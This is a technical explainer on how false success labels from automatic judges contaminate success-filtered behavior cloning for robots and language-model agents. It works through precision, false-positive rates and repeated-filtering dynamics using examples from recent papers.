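# How false success labels affect robots and agents that imitate their own judged successes

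## How a false success enters the training data

Success-filtered behavior cloning trains a robot or software agent on its own attempts. The machine tries a task many times, an automatic judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the developers retrain the machine to imitate the attempts that passed. This saves the operator time that human demonstrations require, because practice under an automatic judge can run unattended. For language-model agents, the same method is called rejection fine-tuning.

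When a judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success, the attempt joins the examples to copy. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where a robot logs a success although the outcome was wrong, as when a cube lands two centimeters off target or a peg looks seated but is not. Software agents produce false successes too. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) describe a web agent whose user asked it to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped without buying it. The judge, a language model, accepted the attempt and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

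### The loop

The policy is the model that chooses the actions, and an episode is one complete attempt at a task. In each round, the policy produces a batch of episodes, and the judge accepts some and rejects the rest. The developers discard the rejected episodes and train the policy to imitate the accepted ones. The retrained policy then produces the next batch.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, ran this loop as a baseline, starting from a pretrained robot model that they had fine-tuned on as little as one human demonstration. In each of 20 rounds, they collected 20 episodes, kept those that reached the goal and trained for 500 gradient steps. The success rate rose at first and then leveled off. Kept episodes stayed in the training set through the last round, so with a fallible judge, an early false success would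 stay too. Other versions stop after one round. For example, a baseline in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) collects 30 episodes per task, keeps those flagged as successes and fine-tunes once.

Those experiments ran in simulators, where software can check directly whether the goal was met. For a real robot, someone has to build the judge. It may be a hand-coded check, a trained classifier or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *VLAW* (2026) gives such a model 16 frames of each episode. Asking the model a plain yes-or-no question produced too many false positives, so *VLAW* accepts an episode only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

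### What behavior cloning optimizes

Behavior cloning trains a policy $\pi$ to reproduce recorded actions. If an episode records an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$ at each time step, the usual loss, which *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) applies to recorded games of StarCraft II, is the negative log-probability of those actions:

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Filtering adds a weight. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, write the objective for their robot arm as a sum of log-probabilities in which an accepted episode has weight 1 and a rejected one has weight 0. For a policy that acts step by step, training maximizes

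$$\sum_i w_i \sum_t \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t}), \qquad w_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Some current robot models use a different imitation loss, but the weights do the same job there.

The only information about the outcome in this expression is the judge's verdict, which sets the episode's weight. A peg that stuck a millimeter short therefore has the same weight as a clean placement if the judge accepts both. Correct rejections don't offset these mistakes, because a rejected episode has weight 0 and doesn't train the policy against the behavior in it. If a policy makes the same error in 100 episodes and the judge catches 80 of them, the policy still trains on the other 20 as examples of good work.

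*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, explains why many methods avoid giving failed episodes negative weights. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so an objective with only positive weights has an upper bound and training stays stable. With a negative weight, the objective can grow without limit as the probability of the failed episode approaches zero, and the model can break down. Training only on positives fits the model to the distribution of accepted episodes, including any false successes among them. STaR, ReST and ReST-EM train language models on their own filtered answers in the same way, so most of the arithmetic below also applies to them.

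### The error measures

A verdict on an episode has four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Episode succeeded | true positive: a good example to imitate | false negative: a good example lost |
| Episode failed | false positive, or false success: a failure to imitate | true negative: a failure discarded |

The usual measures count these outcomes against different totals:

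- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of real successes that the judge accepts.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed episodes that the judge accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted episodes that are real successes. One minus precision is the contamination of the training data.

Of these measures, only precision describes the data the policy will imitate. In one of Bedi's simulated tasks, a check that read only the arm's joint sensors passed 500 cube transfers, of which 262 were real, a precision of 52%. Bedi had deliberately disturbed the objects to provoke failures. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because it matters for fine-tuning, and no language-model judge they tested exceeded 70%. They treat recall as a matter of sample efficiency, since a missed success wastes an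 episode but doesn't add a wrong example to the data.

Precision depends on the judge and also on the policy. Let $s$ be the base success rate, the share of episodes in which the current policy really succeeds. Out of $N$ episodes, $sN$ succeed, and the judge accepts $sN \cdot \text{TPR}$ of them. The other $(1-s)N$ fail, and the judge accepts $(1-s)N \cdot \text{FPR}$ of those. Dividing the accepted successes by everything accepted, $N$ cancels:

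$$\text{precision} = \frac{s \cdot \text{TPR}}{s \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-s) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

### Two judges with the same accuracy

A policy that succeeds 30% of the time would average 300 successes and 700 failures over 1,000 episodes. Judge A is lenient, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.95 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.20, so it accepts 285 of the successes and 140 of the failures. Judge B is strict, with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of about 0.029, so it accepts 165 successes and 20 failures.

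Judges A and B each make 155 mistakes, so both are 84.5% accurate. Judge A rejects 15 real successes and accepts 140 failures, while judge B rejects 135 real successes and accepts 20 failures. A policy that imitates the attempts judge A accepts therefore learns from data that is 67% real successes, compared with 89% for judge B.

The tie in accuracy is an accident of $s = 0.30$. With the same two judges and other policies, the numbers come out like this:

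| Base success rate | A: accuracy | A: precision | B: accuracy | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.8% | 20.0% | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 67.1% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 97.7% | 59.2% | 99.4% |

B has higher accuracy for a weak policy and A for a strong one, but B has higher precision throughout. Bedi notes that accuracy is misleading when one class dominates. When only 5% of episodes succeed, a judge that rejects every episode is 95% accurate but supplies no training data.

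Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of failures rejected. It doesn't depend on $s$, but it gives equal weight to the share of successes rejected and the share of failures accepted, so judge A scores higher (0.875 against 0.76). *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language judges of robot episodes, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A strict judge with a TPR of 0.57 and an FPR of 0.03 would get that score, and so would a lenient one with a TPR of 0.94 and an FPR of 0.40. At $s = 0.30$, the strict judge's precision would be 89% and the lenient judge's 50%.

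It helps to rewrite the formula as a ratio of real to false successes among the accepted episodes:

$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The main reason to look at the FPR first is that cutting it from 0.20 to 0.02 multiplies this ratio by ten, while raising the TPR from 0.55 to 1.0 less than doubles it.

Developers of real judges face the same trade-off. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that program robots, cites a vision-language judge tested on a set of demonstration clips. After its developers tuned the instruction, its false positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, but its true positive rate also fell, to 68.8%.

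### Weak policies and new tasks

Contamination is worst when the policy is weak or the task is new, which is also when developers most want the loop to work. At a base success rate of 5%, 1,000 episodes contain 50 successes and 950 failures. Judge A accepts about 48 of the successes and 190 of the failures, so four out of five imitated episodes are failures. Even judge B, which rejects 97% of failures, accepts about as many failures as successes. To keep precision at 90% with a TPR of 0.95, a judge would need an FPR of about 0.6%. At a base rate of 30%, an FPR of 4.5% would be enough.

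A base rate this low is realistic. Kowshik and colleagues report that a robot model fine-tuned on very few demonstrations may succeed in only 2–5% of episodes. At 5%, a round of 20 episodes contains one success. If judge A replaced their goal check, the policy would train on that success and about four failures. Li and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a coding agent built its own check from sixteen episodes. Of the 699 episodes the check then labeled as successes, 91% were failures.

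The calculation simplifies by holding the judge's TPR and FPR fixed while $s$ changes. The FPR is an average over the failures the policy produces, and some failures should be easier to reject than others. An arm that never reaches the cube, for example, should be easier to reject than one that holds the cube just above the tray. If a weak policy's failures are mostly obvious ones, the judge's FPR will be lower than the one measured on near misses, and the contamination will be milder than the table suggests.

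### What the policy copies

Most of the behavior in a false success may be good. In the experiments of Guan and colleagues, a scripted robot arm moves above a cube, descends, closes the gripper, lifts the cube, carries it over the target and lowers it. In a successful run, the arm then opens the gripper. A failure called a hover is identical up to this last step, but the arm keeps holding the cube above the target. Similarly, in the cereal episode, the search was sound but no purchase was made. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language judges often declare success too early, for instance when the robot has picked up an object but has not yet placed it.

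The cloning loss for a step-by-step policy is a sum over time steps, so imitating a hover reinforces the correct approach and grasp, and does harm only at the decision to release. Suppose all 140 failures that judge A accepted at $s = 0.30$ were hovers. The training data would then contain 285 episodes in which the gripper opens at the moment of release and 140 in which it stays shut, after nearly identical observations. A policy that reproduced those proportions would fail to release the cube about one time in three.

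More data of the same kind wouldn't correct a consistent wrong action at a particular point, such as a gripper that opens in the middle of a lift, because the error stays in the average however many episodes there are. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) distinguishes this kind of error from random jitter in the recorded actions, which averages out as the dataset grows.

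In some false successes, the agent's approach is not worth imitating either. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one, and the judge labeled the attempt a success. Because every step was directed at the wrong product, imitating the attempt would teach an agent to misread the page.

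### What the formula leaves open

The arithmetic gives the composition of the training data but not the success rate of the resulting policy, so experiments are needed to find which error measure best predicts that rate. In an early comparison, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) filtered human demonstrations of a gear-insertion task with two judges, which had balanced accuracies of 99.1% and 95.0%. The resulting policies differed little, succeeding in 33% and 30% of 100 episodes. This was a mild test because both judges were very good and human operators had supplied the episodes, and the researchers wrote that the effects of false positives and false negatives needed more study.

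A stricter judge also leaves less data. Judge B's data is cleaner, but it contains only 165 successes where judge A would have kept 285. *AlphaStar Unplugged* notes that filtering raises the quality of the data but hurts generalization by leaving fewer episodes. An overly strict judge can leave no data at all. Gumbsch and colleagues tuned their judge's instruction with an objective that gave rejecting failures a hundred times the weight of accepting successes. The search could get stuck on instructions that made the judge reject everything, and they had to restart it several times from different points.

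It is harder to tell from a single application of the formula whether the harm compounds over repeated rounds. If imitation raises $s$, the next batch contains fewer failures, so precision improves even with the same judge. But the policy also learns from the failures the judge accepts, which can make them a larger share of the remaining failures and raise the FPR.

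## What repeated filtering does in theory

The simplest model of the loop assumes that each new policy reproduces its training data exactly. If 67% of the accepted episodes are real successes, the next policy succeeds 67% of the time. One round's precision becomes the next round's base success rate, and the same formula applies again.

### The ideal case

The calculation is easiest in odds. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time has odds of success of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Filtering multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, as shown earlier. If both rates stay the same, the success rate $s_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

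$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\right)^t$$

The lenient judge A multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, in every round. The strict judge B multiplies them by about 19.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 30% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 97.9% |
| Judge B | 30% | 89.2% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| Judge A, weaker policy | 5% | 20.0% | 54.3% | 84.9% |

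With the weaker policy, only one in five attempts in judge A's first training set is a success. Training on it still quadruples the success rate, because only one in twenty of the unfiltered attempts succeeded.

Halving a judge's false positive rate (FPR) doubles the factor by which each round of filtering multiplies the policy's odds of success, while raising its recall from 0.8 to 1 increases that factor by only a quarter. For example, with a recall of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, one round raises a policy's success rate from 30% to 63%. With half the FPR it would reach 77%, and with perfect recall 68%. The gap widens with more rounds. After three, halving the FPR makes the odds eight times what they would be with the original judge, while perfect recall makes them about twice as high.

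In this model, any judge whose TPR exceeds its FPR eventually brings the policy close to 100% success, but this can take many rounds. A judge that accepts 55% of successes and 50% of failures would need 32 rounds to take a policy from 30% to 90%. A threshold similar to TPR > FPR also appears in reinforcement learning.

The exception is a task that the policy never solves, since odds of zero stay at zero. Sampling more doesn't help on such a task and can hurt. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training language models to solve math problems, points out that the share of false positives among accepted answers doesn't depend on the number of samples. But more samples make a very hard problem more likely to yield at least one accepted answer and enter the training set. Judge A would accept at least one of 20 attempts at an impossible task about 99% of the time.

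*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the single-step version of the multiplication rule for any verifier that checks candidate answers. The proof requires that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so every failure must have the same chance of passing. The paper also shows that several verifiers in a row multiply the odds by the product of their ratios, provided that their errors are independent given correctness. A training loop uses the same judge in every round, so the ideal case holds only if that judge's mistakes in each round are independent of its mistakes in the others.

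### One failure type that always passes

Real judges rarely err at random. Suppose again that all of judge A's false successes are hovers, in which the arm never releases the cube. Of 1,000 episodes, 300 succeed, 140 end in a hover and 560 fail in other ways. The judge accepts 95% of the successes, every hover and none of the other failures. Its FPR is 140/700, still 0.20, and a table of its right and wrong verdicts would be the same as before.

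The first round also looks the same. The policy trains on 285 successes and 140 hovers and reaches a 67% success rate. But hovers are now the only failures, and the judge accepts all of them. Because it still rejects 5% of the successes, the share of hovers slowly grows.

| Policy | Even errors: real success | Even errors: judge accepts | Hovers only: real success | Hovers only: judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
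| Start | 30.0% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| After round 1 | 67.1% | 70.3% | 67.1% | 96.6% |
| After round 2 | 90.6% | 88.0% | 65.9% | 96.7% |
| After round 3 | 97.9% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 96.8% |

By round 15, fewer than half of the episodes succeed. The judge hasn't changed, but its false positive rate has risen from 20% to 100% because the policy now fails in only one way, which the judge always accepts. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the hover case was going better.

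*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a similar gap in a simulation. The verifier accepted every answer in one region of the inputs and checked answers well elsewhere. A classifier was trained for eight rounds on its own accepted answers and a teacher's corrections of the rejected ones. By the end, the error in the delivered answers was 4.5% as measured by the verifier, but the true error was 29.6%. The classifier's raw error still fell from 43.8% to 35.6%, because what it learned from the corrections carried over to the region where the verifier accepted everything. Success-filtered cloning discards rejected episodes, so it has no such corrections to learn from.

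A failure type that always passes does much more damage when the judge has low recall. Suppose judge B's false successes also come from a single type, which makes up 2% of episodes and always passes. The policy reaches 89% after one round. In each later round, the judge rejects 45% of the successes but none of these failures, so the success rate falls to 82%, 71% and then 58%. Judge B does much better than judge A when errors are spread evenly, but here its lead is only a few points by the third round, and it is behind by the fourth. The rule that FPR matters more than recall therefore depends on how the errors are distributed.

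The result also depends on which successes the judge rejects. If judge B always rejected the same kinds of success, such as placements at the far edge of the tray, the policy would stop producing them after one round. The judge would then accept everything the policy did, and the success rate would stay at 89%.

### The exact rule for one step

Guan and colleagues give a formula for a single filtering step that doesn't assume even errors. Let $z$ be something the policy can choose again, such as the height at which the arm stops lowering the cube. The current policy chooses $z$ with probability density $p_t(z)$. Let $\alpha_t(z)$ be the chance that the judge accepts the resulting episode, averaged over random differences between scenes and executions. Among the accepted episodes, each choice then has the density

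$$q_t(z) = p_t(z) \times \frac{\alpha_t(z)}{A_t}$$

Here $A_t$ is the overall acceptance rate, the average of $\alpha_t$ over everything the policy does. For a set of failures $B$ and a set of successes $S$, with average acceptance rates $\bar\alpha_{B,t}$ and $\bar\alpha_{S,t}$, it follows that

$$\frac{q_t(B)}{q_t(S)} = \frac{p_t(B)}{p_t(S)} \times \frac{\bar\alpha_{B,t}}{\bar\alpha_{S,t}}$$

If $B$ contains all failures and $S$ all successes, this is the odds rule again, with FPR and TPR as the two acceptance rates.

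A failure type grows relative to success when the judge accepts it more often than it accepts successes, $\bar\alpha_{B,t} > \bar\alpha_{S,t}$. Its share of the data grows when the judge accepts it more often than the average episode, $\bar\alpha_{B,t} > A_t$. With a weak policy the average acceptance rate is low, so a failure type's share of the data can easily grow without the failure type growing relative to success.

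For example, suppose hovers make up 28% of episodes and judge A accepts half of them and no other failures, which again gives an FPR of 0.20. In the first round, the judge accepts 42.5% of all episodes. Its acceptance rate for hovers is higher, at 50%, so their share rises to 33%. Its rate for successes is higher still, so their share rises from 30% to 67%. In the second round, the overall acceptance rate is 80%, well above the rate for hovers, so their share falls to 21%. It falls to 12% in the third. An experiment that stopped after one round would show hovers becoming more common, even though more rounds would make them rarer.

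After $T$ rounds, the formula gives $p_T(z) \propto p_0(z)\,\alpha(z)^T$, if each policy reproduces the filtered data exactly and the acceptance probabilities never change. Guan and colleagues point out that if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same image, and the policy also reproduces its images exactly, the first round would remove everything the judge rejects and later rounds would remove nothing. Every $\alpha$ would be 0 or 1, so raising it to a higher power would not change it. Under judge A, the policy would stop at 67% whichever failures had got through. The climb to 98% in the ideal case depends on randomness, because the same choice has to play out a little differently each time for the judge to get another chance to catch it.

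Randomness also limits what a policy can learn from its successes. If the arm does the same thing in every episode and the cube settles properly by chance in 30% of them, filtering yields a training set that is 67% successes. A policy trained on that set still succeeds 30% of the time, because it learns the same actions and the outcome still depends on chance.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, work this out for repeated imitation in which each action's weight is the return that followed it. In state $s$, the new probability of action $a$ is

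$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)}$$

where $Q$ is the expected return after taking that action and $V$ is the average over the policy's actions. Suppose the only return is a 1 at the end of an accepted episode. Then, leaving aside any discount for delay, $Q$ is the chance of acceptance after the action. An action becomes more common if it leads to acceptance more often than the alternatives do. If all actions have the same chance, the policy doesn't change, as with the lucky cube.

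### Where the loop settles

Štrupl and colleagues proved that the expected return never falls from one round to the next, and that the policy converges to the global optimum if it can represent any distribution over actions. The main proof assumes positive rewards, and an appendix treats the harder case where rewards can be zero. These guarantees are useful only if the reward is correct, because when the reward is a judge's verdict, the optimal policy is the one the judge accepts most often.

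Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, reached a similar result for image generators that train repeatedly on the images users pick. In their model, a user sees $K$ images and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a reward. When $K$ is large, one round multiplies the density of each image by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so $e^{r(x)}$ takes the place of the acceptance probability. Over many rounds, the model converges to the highest-reward images that the initial model could produce, and the probability of all other images goes to zero. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of the reward, so progress can slow as the images become more alike.

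Filtering can reduce variety by unintentionally selecting for certain differences. Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small images per round and kept 2,500, favoring those that a classifier labeled most confidently. The reward didn't explicitly favor any of the ten classes, but their shares became steadily more unequal. A success judge that gives higher confidence to placements close to the camera could narrow a robot's policy in the same way.

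Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved where such a loop ends when the verifier is systematically wrong. They used linear regression, in which a label $y$ equals $x^\top\theta^\star$ plus noise and the goal is to estimate the true coefficients $\theta^\star$. The learner fits a first estimate to a small real dataset. In each round it generates new labels from its current estimate, the verifier accepts some of them, and the learner refits to the accepted ones alone. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a label if

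$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias. The radius $r$ sets its tolerance, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise.

Repeated filtering moves the learner's estimate toward the verifier's, whatever the true value is. Suppose that for one input the learner predicts 10, the verifier's estimate is 8, and the verifier accepts anything from 5 to 11. The generated labels scatter around 10. The verifier rejects those above 11 but hardly any at the low end, so the accepted labels average less than 10, and refitting to them moves the learner's estimate toward 8. The next round moves it further. If the true value is 8.5, the learner improves as its estimate falls from 10 to 8.5, then gets worse until it settles at 8.

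The convergence theorem puts a bound on $D_k$, the expected squared distance between the learner's estimate and the verifier's after $k$ rounds:

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\sigma^2\sum_{m=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2m-1}}{n_{k-m}}$$

The factor $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, so the influence of the starting point shrinks geometrically. The sum is sampling noise. In it, $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $n_j$ is the number of verified samples for each coefficient in round $j$. If $n_j$ grows without limit, the noise also disappears and the learner converges to $\theta_c$. If $n_j$ stays fixed, some noise remains in the bound.

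Yi and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. With an unbiased verifier, the estimate converges to the truth. With a small bias, the estimate improves at first, because filtering reduces the random error from the small initial dataset, and then levels off or gets worse as the bias becomes the main source of error. With a large bias, it ends up worse than it began. In this model, making the verifier stricter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the estimate converges to, even when the verifier is biased and that value is wrong.

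Their simulations agreed with the theorem. Over 60 rounds, as the number of samples grew from 100 to 5,500, the estimate approached the biased verifier's estimate rather than the truth. They also tested a handwritten-digit generator that started from 500 real images. With a strong verifier, its images improved quickly and then leveled off, slightly worse than those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

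The comparison with robots is loose because regression has a single true answer and a natural measure of distance from it, and the proof uses a special arrangement of the inputs. In a robot loop, the closest thing to $\theta_c$ is the behavior the judge accepts most reliably. That behavior may well be a clean placement, in which case an imperfect judge still leads to a good policy, but in the hover example it is hovering.

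### Learners that follow the majority

These models assume that a policy reproduces the proportions in its data, but some learners settle on the commonest answer instead. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyzed one round of training for a classifier with two classes. A generator labels the examples and gets a fraction $p$ of them wrong. A verifier keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$, which correspond to TPR and FPR. With unlimited data, the trained classifier matches the best possible one perfectly if

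$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

When the failure rate is above this breakdown point, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the right answers. A failure rate below it is equivalent to a precision above one half. The breakdown point is a failure rate of 83% for judge A and 95% for judge B.

This explains how a policy might do much better than its data. Trained on judge A's 285 releases and 140 hovers, a policy that always took the most common action would release the cube every time. But the most common action can differ between situations. If the judge accepted hovers mainly when the cube was dark, hovers could outnumber releases among the dark cubes, and the policy would then fail on every dark cube, even though most of the dataset's success labels were correct.

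With limited data, the results changed gradually. Feng and colleagues trained models to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, using answers from an earlier model. Their verifier accepted every correct answer and let through wrong ones at a rate they could vary. Without filtering, a new model trained on 10 million answers was worse than the model that generated them. With filtering, the new model overtook its generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the verifier accepted about 54% of wrong answers, an odds multiplier of 1.9. In the ideal case, any multiplier above 1 gives an improvement, but here the copying itself lost quality, and the filter had to make up for that first.

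### What the ideal model leaves out

With small batches, the outcome also depends on chance. A policy with a 5% success rate that attempts 20 episodes, the batch size Kowshik and colleagues used, has a 38% chance of producing no success that judge A accepts. It will almost certainly produce at least one failure that judge A accepts as a success. When both happen, the policy trains only on failures, and in the ideal model its success rate falls to zero permanently.

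Fitting a policy that can represent only some distributions can shift behavior even without a judge. Guan and colleagues' policy represents heights with a log-normal curve. If the initial heights are spread evenly between 4 and 50 millimeters, fitting the curve to all of them raises the share below 20 millimeters from 35% to 41%. Their procedure also keeps the probability of releasing the cube between 2% and 98%, so filtering can never eliminate hovers.

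Keeping old data slows both improvement and decline. If the developers keep the first round's accepted episodes alongside the second's, judge A brings the policy to 82% after two rounds instead of 91%. Correct human demonstrations are more useful because they push the policy toward real success in every round. If they make up a fifth of each training set, the success rate in the example where hovers always pass no longer drifts downward but reaches 74%, 78% and 82% in successive rounds. In general, a failure type that always passes eventually disappears if the demonstrations' share exceeds one minus the TPR. That threshold is 5% for judge A and 45% for judge B.

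Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing original data into every round raises the average reward above its starting level and, if the curated share is small enough, limits how far the model can drift. But in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from deliberately misleading curation.

Small action errors add up within an episode. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions, and the policy copies each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, Aksu's rule for chains of dependent steps gives a success rate of 0.99²⁰, or 82%, even when the training data is perfect. With this loss added to every round of the ideal loop, the success rate settles at 77% under judge A and 81% under judge B, only four points higher even though B is a far better judge, because copying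 errors dominate.

Losses of this kind may be one reason why real loops improve more slowly than the formula suggests. With an error-free judge, the formula predicts that after one round a model will always succeed on every problem it had solved at least once. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a language model on its own verified answers. The share of problems it could solve within eight attempts rose in both rounds, but only gradually, and on the easier problems the second gain was smaller than the first.

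Finally, TPR and FPR change as the policy changes. Rajput and colleagues gave one verifier math solutions from language models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, whose mistakes were more convincing. This compares separate models rather than successive rounds, but it suggests that the judge's multiplier may shrink as the policy gets better. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, similarly notes that error guarantees calibrated on a frozen policy weaken once the policy trains against the verifier. Even a separate acceptance rate for each failure type may not be enough, since Guan and colleagues found that rates measured in advance poorly predicted the later rounds of their cube experiment.

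## How much failed data a cloned policy tolerates

A policy trained on data that is 67% successes may succeed much more or much less than 67% of the time. To measure the effect of failed data, researchers mix a known number of failures into a dataset, train a policy on it once and count how often the policy succeeds. Some of these policies almost never succeed, while others show no measurable drop in success rate.

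### A bowl dropped in four episodes out of five

The most extreme result comes from *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*. Bedi used a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. In 16 of the 80 training episodes, a scripted controller did the task correctly. In the other 64, the gripper opened partway through the lift and dropped the bowl, and the arm completed the remaining motions without it.

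A policy trained on all 80 episodes succeeded in 3.3% of its attempts, while one trained on only the 16 good episodes succeeded in 93.3%. Both training sets included the same good episodes, so adding the failures caused the drop. The drop was larger than the ideal model predicts, since a policy that copied the proportions in its data would have succeeded about 20% of the time.

Bedi then tried seven filters that score every episode for quality, training the policy on each filter's 60 highest-scoring episodes. The detection score in the table is the chance that a filter ranks a random good episode above a random failed one (the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC), so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Several filters at first had near-perfect detection scores just because they were detecting length, since failed episodes ran to the 500-step limit while good ones ended after about 325. Bedi therefore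 cut every episode to 324 steps before scoring it.

| Filter | What it favors | Detection score | Policy success (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | a late first opening of the gripper | 0.804 | 13.3% ± 16.6 |
| Ensemble | half gripper timing, half smoothness | 0.761 | 91.1% ± 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbors | closeness to known good episodes | 0.712 | 58.9% ± 41.7 |
| Trajectory alignment | similarity to the average good path | 0.638 | 90.0% ± 0.0 |
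| Smoothness | smooth changes of speed | 0.447 | 63.3% ± 30.7 |
| Isolation forest | ordinary action statistics | 0.440 | 3.3% ± 0.0 |
| Entropy | little variation in the actions | 0.280 | 77.8% ± 12.6 |

The best detector led to a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time, while trajectory alignment, a much weaker detector, led to one that succeeded 90.0% of the time. Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between the two columns, but the figures in the table give about +0.07. Both values are close to zero, though with only seven filters, a moderate real correlation could easily go undetected.

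### Training sets that were still mostly failures

Every filter kept 60 of the 80 episodes, but only 16 of the 80 were successes. Each filtered set therefore included at least 44 failures, so precision could not exceed 16/60, or 27%. The two best policies succeeded about 90% of the time, even though at least 73% of their training episodes were failures. Bedi doesn't calculate the limit on precision and describes these two policies' training sets as consistently high in quality.

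The number of failures can't easily explain the gap between filters either. There are 16 × 64 = 1,024 ways to pair a good episode with a failed one, and a detection score of 0.804 means that gripper timing ranked about 201 of those pairs wrongly. If it had dropped five good episodes, each would have ranked below all 49 failures it kept, making 245 wrong pairs. Leaving ties aside, it therefore dropped at most four good episodes and kept between 12 and 16. By the same reasoning, trajectory alignment kept between 9 and 16. It kept at most four more good episodes than gripper timing, and it may have kept fewer than gripper timing did.

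Part of the explanation may be that the policy can see its own gripper. In a failed episode the gripper stays closed until it releases the bowl, and few episodes release at the same time. If the 64 releases were spread evenly over 40 time steps, each step would have one or two releases, while at least 16 other episodes were still holding the bowl. A policy that sees a closed gripper and follows the average would keep holding, whether it trained on 64 failures or 44. But if it couldn't observe whether the gripper had already opened, it would drop the bowl in both cases, because most of the commands recorded late in the lift keep the gripper open.

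Neither version explains why removing 20 episodes raised success from 3% to 90%. The real policy may be close to a tipping point, where small differences in the data decide whether it holds or drops the bowl. This could happen, for example, because the fingers take a few steps to open and look almost closed in the meantime. The spread between runs is consistent with this. The nearest-neighbor result, 58.9% ± 41.7, is what three runs of 0%, 87% and 90% would give.

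Bedi explains the gripper timing result by saying the method kept the failures with late releases and dropped some good episodes. Late releases are also closer together in the lift, which might be enough to make the policy release at that height. Trajectory alignment supposedly removed the most harmful failures, but Bedi doesn't show why they were more harmful than the 44 or more that stayed. Two simple controls would help: 60 random episodes, and all 16 good episodes with 44 random failures. It is also unclear which inputs the policy received, because the ones Bedi lists add up to 14 numbers and the stated total is 26.

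Bedi chose 80% contamination to get a strong signal and suggests that 20–40% is more typical of real datasets. One task, one defect and three training runs are also little evidence for a general rule. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) repeated the experiment on three tasks with five runs each, using the same defect and the same mix of 16 good and 64 failed episodes.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
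|---|---|---|---|
| Good episodes only | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| All 80 episodes | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| Best of three filters, keeping 60 | 92.0% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| Worst of three filters, keeping 60 | 86.0% | 58.0% | 22.7% |

A policy can do well on data that is at least 73% failures, as the first task shows, but the third task shows that this doesn't always happen. On the second task, the policy succeeded 64% of the time with no filter, but results varied widely between runs. The five policies trained with one filter succeeded in 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of their attempts. The share of failures in the data is therefore a poor guide on its own to how well a policy will do.

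### Consistent and scattered errors

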